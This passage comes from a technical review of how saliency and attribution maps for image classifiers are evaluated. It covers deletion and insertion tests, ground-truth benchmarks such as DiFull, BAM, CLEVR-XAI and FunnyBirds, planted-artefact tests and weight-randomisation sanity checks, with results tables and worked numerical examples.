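| Input×Gradient (fine) | 0.153 | 0.363 | 0.084 | 0.220 |
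| Integrated Gradients (fine) | 0.138 | 0.386 | 0.078 | 0.248 |
| Grad-CAM++ (coarse) | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.112 | 0.316 |
| RISE (coarse) | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.113 | 0.439 |

On EfficientNet, fine maps score better on the deletion test, and coarse maps score better on the insertion test. Someone who reported only deletion would therefore recommend attribution at the input, but would recommend a coarse map if they reported only insertion. On ResNet50, coarse maps score better on both tests, so the results don't depend on grain alone.

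The shape of the curve can reveal a problem that the area under it, a single number, hides. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and found that Integrated Gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. Occlusion and LRP did not show this pattern. The review links the early drop to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes that mislead a network without removing what a person would call evidence.

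Retraining seems to reverse the advantage. A network that trains on images with scattered gaps can learn to fill them from the neighbouring pixels, but it cannot recover a whole missing object. This fits Hooker and colleagues' observation that the two successful methods in ROAR removed whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested the idea directly. In ROAR on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM did slightly better than the finer maps of the paper's own method, InputIBA. The two performed alike after the researchers smoothed the InputIBA maps, so Grad-CAM's small lead may have come entirely from its coarseness.

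ROAD probably favours coarse maps for a similar reason. On CIFAR-10, directly neighbouring pixels correlate at 0.89, so interpolation nearly restores an isolated pixel and removing it has little effect. Rong and colleagues compared only pixel-level methods, so their results do not show how large this bias is.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attributed the poor deletion scores of two-layer maps on brain scans to the maps' fineness, arguing that a finer map removes scattered pixels and so damages the image less. In the Grad-CAM experiment, however, removing scattered pieces did more damage. The two cases are not quite comparable, because an upsampled map from a 30×30 grid removes small blobs rather than single pixels. Still, whether scattering increases or reduces the damage depends on the size of the removed pieces and what fills them, so a map's fineness cannot be assumed to explain a bad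 score.

To compare layers more fairly, one can add up each map's scores within the same patches and then delete whole patches, so that every map is tested at the same resolution. The breast MRI study also ranked and removed whole patches, but it calculated the patch scores by interpolation. Sums of pixel scores should include the negative ones, because in the toy network the positive scores alone made the less important half of the input look more important. Deleting whole patches does not test the detail inside them, so if a pixel map and a late-layer map agree patch by patch, the test cannot show whether the pixel map's finer structure is real.

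## Tests in which part of the right answer is known

In a removal test, researchers infer what a network used from how its output changes when they damage the image. They can avoid relying on this inference by building a network or dataset for which they already know part of the answer. They may know that some region cannot affect the class score, or that the network needs some region to do its task. The rest of the true map is unknown, but a map that contradicts the known part is wrong.

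### Grids with disconnected photographs

Rao and colleagues built a strict test of this kind from the 2×2 grids of the grid pointing game. In that game each class score depends on all four photographs, so a map that marks more than one may be right. In their fully disconnected version, DiFull, the convolutional layers process each photograph separately and each photograph has its own classification head, so the class score from the top left head depends only on the top left photograph. Painting over the other three photographs would not remove their influence, because the network would still process the painted squares.

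The researchers also put the same class in two places. Suppose the top left and bottom right photographs both show a goldfish, and the map is for the top left head. A faithful map marks only the top left goldfish, while a method that highlights anything typical of the class marks both.

Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly at every layer, since the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. Its score dropped slightly at later layers, where a covering patch more often overlaps two photographs. RISE did poorly because it covers random parts of the whole grid at once, so a pixel in a disconnected photograph gets credit whenever it is visible at the same time as pixels that do affect the output.

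Grad-CAM at the final layer marked both goldfish. A map that marks both equally and nothing else would score 0.5. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole grid, so a channel with a high weight because of the connected goldfish also marks the other one. LayerCAM weights each cell separately and avoided this error.

This failure is weaker evidence about ordinary networks than it seems, since position matters here only because of DiFull's separate heads. In a normal ResNet, both goldfish contribute to the class score, so Grad-CAM is right to mark both.

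DiPart, the partly disconnected version, is closer to an ordinary network. Its convolutional layers run over the whole grid and only the heads are separate, so a head can receive some information from neighbouring photographs, as far as the receptive fields reach across the border. The results resembled those of DiFull, but the gradient-based methods scored lower at layers closer to the input. These lower scores need not be errors, because pixels just across the border can affect the head, which makes the right answer less certain than in DiFull.

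Rao and colleagues consider a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good method. Neither DiFull nor the ordinary grid game measures how a map divides its scores within the correct photograph. The plain gradient at the input also passes DiFull, although it localises poorly in the grid game.

LRP passed too, with a caveat. Rao and colleagues show that one can rewrite a network without changing its output so that LRP gives high scores to pixels with no influence. A small example shows how this can happen:

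$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 .$$

For positive inputs, $y$ equals $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. At $x = (1, 3)$ the hidden units are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. The $z^+$-rule passes the whole relevance of 1 to $h_1$, the only unit that raised the output, and then divides it between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 1 to 3, so $x_2$ receives 0.75. If the network computed $y = x_1$ directly, the same rule would assign $x_2$ no relevance.

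### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, ran a similar test on a more realistic network. They removed the last pooling step from a VGG16 so that its final grid has 14×14 cells, fixed at zero all weights from the lower nine rows of this grid to the classifier, and then trained the network on ImageNet. The receptive fields of the upper five rows still cover much of the photograph, but the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) cannot affect the output. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network with no weights fixed at zero.

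The test images show one animal in the unusable band and another of the same class above it. For the first set of 100 images, the researchers joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. For the second set, also of 100, they asked an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another. They then measured how much of each map's magnitude lay in the band:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{band}} \rVert}{\lVert L \rVert},$$

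where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared scores. This number is easy to misread as a share of the total attribution. An evenly coloured map would get $\sqrt{0.24} \approx 49\%$, and a map with $\mu = 22.7\%$ has only about 5% of its squared scores in the band.

| Map | Joined photographs: $\mu$, % | Generated images: $\mu$, % |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
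| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The correct value is zero, but every method that uses one weight per channel gave a higher value. ScoreCAM sets these weights by masking the image instead of averaging gradients, so averaging gradients is not the only cause of the error. EigenCAM did no better than a uniform map. It extracts the dominant pattern from the activations and uses neither the gradients nor the class, so its formula doesn't account for which cells the classifier can use.

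HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is zero in all nine blocked rows. For the same reason, it left the lowest 61% of the image blank, although only the lowest 24% has no influence. (Nine of 14 rows is 64%, but interpolation spreads a little colour downwards from the fifth row.) Pixels in the other 37% of the blank area can affect the class score through the receptive fields of the upper cells, but upsampling assigns each cell's score only to the corresponding image patch. HiResCAM therefore correctly identified the cells the classifier used but missed some pixels that could affect the score. The measure $\mu$ does not penalise this omission, and would give a perfect score to any map with a completely blank lower half.

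Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a much smaller network, with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and a single layer of weights. They set the weights for the lower half of the grid to zero, so that half cannot affect the output, and draw all other weights at random. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score at any position has a positive lower bound that grows with the pixel values there. On average, Grad-CAM therefore colours every part of the image that is not black, including the lower half.

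The final ReLU largely explains why. With random weights, the weighted sum of the channels is positive about as often as negative, and the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem therefore describes an average over untrained networks and does not predict the map of any particular trained network. It also covers only one layer of weights after the pooling step. The VGG16 experiment has neither limit, so it is the better evidence about networks in use.

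### Objects pasted onto scenes

Researchers can block connections in a network to establish where a map must not show attribution. To test whether a map marks what the network does use, they deliberately add evidence to the data, but they then need a reason to believe that the network relies on it.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared two networks. For their dataset, BAM, they cut out objects of ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object class appears in every kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the first network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance level, while the second network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite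 effect. The test relies only on the objects mattering more to the first network than to the second, which these results clearly show.

One of their scores measures how much more attribution the object receives in the object network than in the scene network. Grad-CAM did best among the attribution maps. Another score uses the scene network alone and counts how often the pasted object receives less attribution than the scenery it covers, as it should. On this score, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, although the plain gradient had differed little between the two networks.

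For a third score, Yang and Kim added a patch that looks like a dog and adjusted its pixels until the patch hardly changed the network's output. Most methods gave this patch much more attribution than the original background in over 80% of images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. Methods that multiply by the input, such as Input×Gradient, respond to a conspicuous patch even when it hardly affects the output.

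In a more graded version of the test, the researchers varied how many of the ten scene classes always contained a dog. When only the bamboo forest class did, removing the dog reduced accuracy on bamboo forest images from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes contained a dog, removing it reduced accuracy only from 95% to 93%, because the dog no longer indicated the scene. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this change closely, while guided backpropagation outlined the dog every time.

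In BAM, however, Yang and Kim applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and the other methods to the pixels, so some of Grad-CAM's lead may come from the choice of layer, as in the multi-layer comparison by Rao and colleagues. Averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, also does no harm at that layer of a ResNet-50.

### Questions about rendered objects

Grad-CAM came last in a test with a different kind of network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated pictures of three to ten geometric objects on a plain grey surface. Each picture was paired with a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object matters, so the same picture can have several right answers. The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly.

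The network could hardly have answered correctly without using the object, because the objects' attributes are random. This argument is strongest for questions about colour, because in these pictures only the object itself shows its colour, while a shadow might reveal its shape. The methods scored about the same on colour questions as on the others, which suggests that the network mostly used the object for the other questions too. Still, the network has to find the tiny cyan sphere among the other objects, so a faithful map may give those some attribution.

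The table shows the average share of each map that fell on the correct object, on correct objects of more than 1,000 pixels, and on any object.

| Method | Correct object | Correct object, if large | Any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
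| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline of average colour but only 0.27 with a black one, probably because the whole grey surface differs from black and so receives attribution. The researchers also tried ten ways of merging scores from the three colour channels, and the best ones for this measure squared them. Squaring concentrates a map on its highest scores, so if the object has a total score of 3 at one pixel and the background has 1 at another, the object's share rises from 75% to 90%.

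Grad-CAM's poor result has at least two likely causes. After the last convolution, this network pairs the grid cells, joins each pair with the question and passes it through several fully connected layers. The gradient can therefore vary widely between cells, and averaging it discards much of the information about which object the question selected. The map is also coarse, and many objects are small. On large objects, the share of Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels that lay on the correct object rose from 0.17 to 0.55.

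Guided backpropagation did fairly well on CLEVR-XAI, even though Rebuffi and colleagues had found that its maps hardly depend on the class. The two results are compatible because Arras and colleagues always explained the answer that the network gave, and the question had already directed the later layers towards one object. A method can find that object by following the strongest signals, whichever answer it is meant to explain. CLEVR-XAI therefore tests whether a map follows the network's selection of an object, but it is a weak test of sensitivity to the class.

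### Birds with removable parts

In both of these datasets, the right answer is a region. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests whether maps also rank several relevant regions correctly. It uses 50 species of cartoon bird that differ in their beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. Software can render any bird with any of these parts missing, which leaves no hole to fill, as cutting a part out of a photograph would. Half of the training set consisted of birds with randomly chosen parts removed, so incomplete birds were not unusual inputs for the networks.

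The importance of a part is then the drop in the class score when the software leaves it out. This answer comes from the network under study, not from an assumption about what it ought to have learned. The researchers scored 24 combinations of network and method on three properties:

- **Completeness:** whether the map marks the parts that suffice for the prediction and leaves out irrelevant ones.
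- **Correctness:** whether it ranks the parts by their measured importance.
- **Contrastivity:** whether a map for another species marks the parts that belong to that species.

The table gives the average of the three scores, with correctness alone in brackets.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 (0.67) | 0.81 (0.59) | 0.82 (0.65) |
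| Grad-CAM | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.66 (0.70) |
| RISE | 0.78 (0.73) | 0.62 (0.56) | 0.77 (0.79) |
| Input×Gradient | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.64 (0.54) | 0.57 (0.51) |

Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work on all three networks. The LRP variant by Chefer and colleagues reached 0.86 on the transformer. The built-in maps of BagNet had the best result overall, 0.90. BagNet is a network that classifies small patches separately and combines the results.

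Correctness scores were weak throughout. The score is a rank correlation rescaled with 0.5 meaning no relation, so 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of 0.34. The methods often found the important parts but ranked them poorly.

Grad-CAM's result on the ResNet-50 shows that an exact map of the last layer may reveal little about the image. Because this network ends in global average pooling, Grad-CAM's scores for the grid cells are exactly right for the head, apart from the values it sets to zero. Yet the correlation between these scores and the measured importance of the parts was only 0.10. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse maps localise small parts badly, and wide receptive fields would make this worse.

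The importance measurement, like occlusion, removes one part at a time, so it can underrate parts that can substitute for each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat parts as if the network processed them individually. A low correctness score may therefore reflect an error in the map or a different definition of contribution.

### Random labels and a planted artefact

High accuracy alone does not show which evidence a network uses. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues built a dataset in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. They expected faithful maps to mark the background because a trained network could classify images from the background alone. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify images from the animal alone just as well,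 so a map that marked the animal might have been right.

Their own test destroys the original evidence first. They took photographs of two bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every image with one of the labels. The bird now reveals nothing about the label, so a network that uses only the bird is right half of the time on average. A network that does much better must be using the artefact. More generally, if each label stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, expected accuracy without the artefact cannot exceed

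$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.8$, for example, a network that reaches 95% accuracy on a large test set must be using the artefact for at least some of its decisions.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way with random labels, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, they measured how much of the absolute attribution fell on the region where the artefact was or would have been. The region matters even when the artefact is absent, because the network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other label, so a map that marks an empty corner may be correct.

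None of the five methods (SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the region. The best was SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for an even map. Maps often identified a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence.

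The expected 100% is a little too strict, though, because features that reveal nothing about the label can still change the score. Suppose the class score is $10w + b$, where $w$ is 1 if the watermark is present and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the bird's contribution, which varies between −3 and 3. If the network chooses the first label whenever the score exceeds 5, it is always right. Yet in an image with $w = 1$ and $b = 3$, the bird supplies 3 of the 13 units, so a faithful map puts 23% of the attribution outside the watermark. This objection applies to most tests with planted evidence but not to DiFull or the blocked VGG16, where missing connections rule out any such influence on the score.

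A second result is harder to dismiss. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must rely more on the artefact, so its maps should highlight the artefact more. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this consistently. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and artefact.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

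The layer may be part of the reason here too. The model applied its attention weights to the output of a recurrent network, which processes the text in both directions and mixes information between words, so the vector for "beer" in "the beer" could already contain information about the article.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers disagree about how firmly the data alone can establish the right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that planted evidence can be trusted only when combined with handcrafted models, because trained networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly criticizes tests on tabular data that define the answer independently of the model. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that plants features in time series, accepts the weaker argument that if the planted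 feature is the only information about the class and the model is accurate, the model probably relies on that feature. Random labels and removal checks strengthen this argument, but only a handcrafted or disconnected model makes it certain.

Attribution methods can fail even on simple tasks. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) builds on earlier experiments with datasets made from logical rules. In those experiments, every method analysed missed some of the necessary information in at least some cases.

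Planted evidence may also be too easy to find. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution maps respond to whatever stands out visually, so an artificial lesion in a medical scan can make a method look better than it is. Pasted dogs and brightly coloured beaks may have the same effect. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues only partly support this, since making an artefact more visible consistently helped only SHAP with watermarks. But people hope a map will reveal hidden artefacts, so it makes sense to plant features that blend into the image.

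Researchers can also use known answers to check other tests, as Domeniconi and colleagues did with their planted shapes. Of the tests they compared, Average Drop agreed least with the known answers, both on the planted shapes and on FunnyBirds, their second dataset.

### From artificial models to ordinary ones

The main objection to all these tests is that they use artificial models, such as a classifier for cartoon birds or a network with half of its connections missing. A method might fail on these and work well on an ordinary network, or the reverse. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic settings, concedes that they may look primitive but defends them as a laboratory for checking methods before use. Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones.

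Their reply works against the general claim that highlighted pixels are pixels the network used, because one map with colour in the unusable band refutes it. Anyone who relies on the method then has to explain why it should work in the case at hand.

A failure carries over to another network or layer only where its cause is also present, and sometimes that cause is known. Grad-CAM marks irrelevant positions when the layers after the chosen one treat positions differently. This happens in VGG16, in the network in CLEVR-XAI and at most earlier layers, but not at the final spatial layer of an ordinary ResNet. HiResCAM's blank area has a more general cause. In practically every deep convolutional network, a cell's receptive field extends beyond the patch under it, so the same error can occur wherever people read an upsampled map pixel by pixel.

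Good results carry over less easily. LRP did best in CLEVR-XAI, but on a network of only 12 layers and with settings chosen for the test. Its scores can also change when someone rewrites a network without changing its output. The ranking of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients reversed between BAM and CLEVR-XAI, and within FunnyBirds it changed with the network. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their findings appear to translate well to real data because the findings agree with earlier studies. That agreement is modest support, since most of those studies had no known answers to check against. Hesse and colleagues also recommend testing on natural images alongside FunnyBirds.

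Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before anyone interprets the real model. Suppose a hospital wants to check whether its cancer classifier relies on a timestamp that one clinic prints on its scans. It could take scans without timestamps, assign them random labels, add a timestamp to every scan with one of the labels, and train the same type of network on them. If the planned method, applied at the planned layer, does not mark the timestamp, the hospital should not be reassured when a map of the real classifier leaves the timestamp unmarked. If it does, the hospital has some evidence that the method can find artefacts of similar size and visibility in that type of network.

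## Tests that randomise the model

A randomisation test starts from the network that people want to explain, so it takes less preparation than a test that requires building a dataset and training a second network. Researchers replace some of the network's trained weights with random numbers and compare the attribution maps from before and after the change. If the map still looks the same after the network has lost what it learned, the map cannot have depended on that learning.

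*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) motivated these tests by comparing attribution maps with the output of edge detectors. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data, yet its output closely resembles some attribution maps. Because a bird's edges lie on the bird, a viewer can easily mistake a picture of them for an explanation of why the network recognised a bird.

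### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the output layer and worked down until every layer was random. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. They used Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

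In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The maps should differ, but there is no known correct map to check them against. Zhou and colleagues also used random labels, but they planted an artefact, so they knew what the map should highlight.

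They measured change by computing the rank correlation between the two maps, once with the signs of the scores and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

| Method | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
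| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more fragmented |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changed | Map changed but still marked most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | Signs changed, outline of the object remained | Signs changed, outline remained |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) corrected part of this result in *When Explanations Lie*. They found a bug in the original code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were random, but they confirmed in their own runs that the maps stay the same when only the last layer is random.

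The result for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 5, 0, 4), and the gradient is (2, 1, −1, −1) in the trained network and (3, −1, 2, 1) in the random one. Input×Gradient gives (0, 5, 0, −4) and (0, −5, 0, 4). Every nonzero score changes sign, but the absolute values are identical, because the black pixels score zero whatever the gradient is and the gradients at the other pixels differ only in sign. On Inception v3, the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the correlation without signs stayed high. These methods therefore respond to the weights, but a heatmap that shows only absolute values hides the response.

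### Why rules that keep only positive contributions fail

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in several other methods, including Excitation Backprop and LRP with the $z^+$-rule. They also give a mathematical explanation of why the $z^+$-rule fails.

1. The $z^+$-rule passes relevance from layer $l+1$ to layer $l$ by multiplying it by a matrix, $r_l = Z_l^+ r_{l+1}$. The entries are shares of positive contributions, so none of them is negative.
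2. The whole backward pass is therefore a product of such matrices, $r_0 = Z_0^+ Z_1^+ \cdots Z_{n-1}^+\, r_n$.
3. Each column of the product is the map that results when all relevance starts at one particular unit. Adding another layer replaces the columns with mixtures of the old ones. The mixing weights are never negative, so the new columns lie between the old ones.
4. With every layer the columns move closer together, until they all point in nearly the same direction $c$. The product then has the form $c\,\gamma^{\top}$, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.
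5. Whatever relevance $v$ arrives from the later layers, the result is $c\,\gamma^{\top}v$, which is $c$ times a single number. The later layers can only change the strength of the map, and software removes that difference when it normalises the map for display.

Two units per layer are enough to watch this happen. Let every layer use the matrix

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

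| Layers passed | All relevance starts at unit 1 | All relevance starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.57, 0.43) |

If unit 1 stood for "cat" and unit 2 for "dog", the two classes would have the same map after four layers. Negative entries can prevent this. A matrix with the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−1, 2) also preserves the total, but it moves (1, 0) and (0, 1) further apart.

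The theorem concerns an infinite chain of layers and excludes some special cases, so Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks. They sent pairs of random relevance vectors back from a late layer and calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. It reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backward rules. With the $z^+$-rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to Input×Gradient in such networks, and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's vectors converged too, which is good evidence that the loss of negative values causes the failure.

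In practice, the maps barely depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the $z^+$-rule gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". This also explains why Rebuffi and colleagues found that Excitation Backprop's maps hardly differed between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly, because each unit passes relevance only to its neighbourhood. This matters for Rao and colleagues' mixed LRP configuration, which used the $z^+$-rule only in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar mixture on VGG-16. The maps changed when the weights were random, but mostly by becoming stronger in some regions and weaker in others. The later layers could determine how much relevance a region received, but not which details stood out inside it. On a ResNet-50, even this mixture converged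 across the whole image. Carrying such a map from the final spatial layer down to the pixels therefore does little to explain why the network preferred one class, because the added detail comes almost entirely from the early layers.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which removes negative signals after each step and so is not a plain product of matrices. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer an explanation for both cases. A hidden unit is active only if its weights point roughly in the direction of the image. If random weights point evenly in all directions, the components of the active units' weights perpendicular to the image cancel, and the weights sum to a vector in the image's direction. In the plain gradient, positive and negative backward signals multiply these weights, so most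 of the sum cancels. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals, so the remaining sum looks like the image.

They prove that for a random network with one very wide hidden layer, the map is approximately a copy of the input. They still defend such maps as showing which input information the network uses in its decision. The proof weakens that defence, because a recognisable dog in the map is no evidence that the network recognises dogs if an untrained network would also produce it.

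### How the chosen layer changes the test

A map at a hidden layer usually combines activations, which depend on the weights below that layer, with gradients, which depend mainly on the weights above it. Randomising only the layers above changes the gradients but not the activations. Randomising only the layers below changes the activations and often the gradients too, because different activations can switch on different ReLUs in the layers above.

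Until it reaches the chosen layer, the cascading test therefore checks only whether the map responds to the gradients. A map built from activations alone cannot change at this stage, so it fails, but it must begin to change once the cascade goes deeper. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues observed both results when testing SVD-Fusion CAM. They used 60 brain scans and five random draws, and applied the single-layer methods at the deepest convolutional layer. The table gives the size of the rank correlation with the original map, where lower means more change.

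| Method | Classifier head random | Head to a middle block random | Head to an early block random |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM (activations only) | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

Randomising the head leaves the network unable to classify anything, but EigenCAM's map does not change. By the last column, its correlation is close to that of the other methods, so comparing only the trained network with a heavily randomised one would not reveal this problem.

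LayerCAM is more instructive because its formula does include gradients, though only the positive ones. It also had the best pointing game score on the tumours among the existing methods, at 30.7%, so a map can evidently find tumours fairly well while hardly depending on the layer that distinguishes between the diagnoses. The experiment did not test LayerCAM at the earlier layers it was designed for, so the result may not hold there.

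The lower figures cannot be used to rank the remaining methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues took the absolute value of each correlation, so even unrelated maps would have an average correlation somewhat above zero. Beyond the head, the results also varied more between random draws than between the gradient-based methods.

For a pixel map, the chosen layer is the input, so every layer of the network lies above it and the pixel values take the place of the activations. Randomising layers never changes these values, so the outline of the object survives in Input×Gradient. The plain gradient looks more sensitive to randomisation because it does not multiply by the pixels.

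### Noisy maps and half-random networks

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One reason is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. Ignoring $C$, the factor is 0.5. Now add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map. The covariance stays at 0.5, the variances rise to 4, and the factor falls to 0.125. The second method seems four times as sensitive to the weights, although the only difference is its noise. A program that returned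 random numbers would do better still. Pixel-level gradients are known to be noisy, so part of their good result may come from this.

Their other objection concerns the half-random networks themselves. When the top layers are random and the lower ones are not, a faithful map should keep some of its structure, for three reasons:

- **Unresponsive features:** if the lower layers do not react to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so the lake should score near zero before and after.
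- **Strong activations:** large activations tend to dominate even under random weights. Take two equally large groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other. By the paper's formula, the chance that both raise a unit's value and the weaker group raises it more is at most about 3%.
- **Skip connections:** these carry signals past the randomised layer. When the researchers randomised one late convolutional layer in a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP maps barely changed. That is the correct behaviour for a network whose output has barely changed.

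These arguments justify some similarity between the maps, but not maps that are nearly identical. VGG-16 has no skip connections, and a random last layer replaces all its class scores. The same regions may still matter, but whether they count for or against a class should change. An unchanged map is suspicious only if the output has changed, so checking the class scores first would settle the ResNet case.

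Top-down randomisation is better for testing whether a map depends on the classifier head. Binder and colleagues suggest that randomising from the bottom up might work better, since it destroys the strong activations first, but a map computed only from activations would then change at the first step and appear to pass.

### The influence of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images can make the maps of trained and random networks look alike. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a faithful map of a trained network marks the digit, and a map of a random network may mark it too. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. The objection also applies to tests that shuffle the labels, because a network that memorises wrong labels still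 has to tell the digits apart by their strokes.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image. In one, each image joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photographs for a random network and for one without the fine-tuning. Its maps also changed clearly when a network had learned to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing.

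This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the narrower claim that it is insensitive to the last layers. The networks in these comparisons can also differ in their early layers, so a map that depended only on the early layers could still change. The evidence is also mainly example pictures. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

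### Two revised tests

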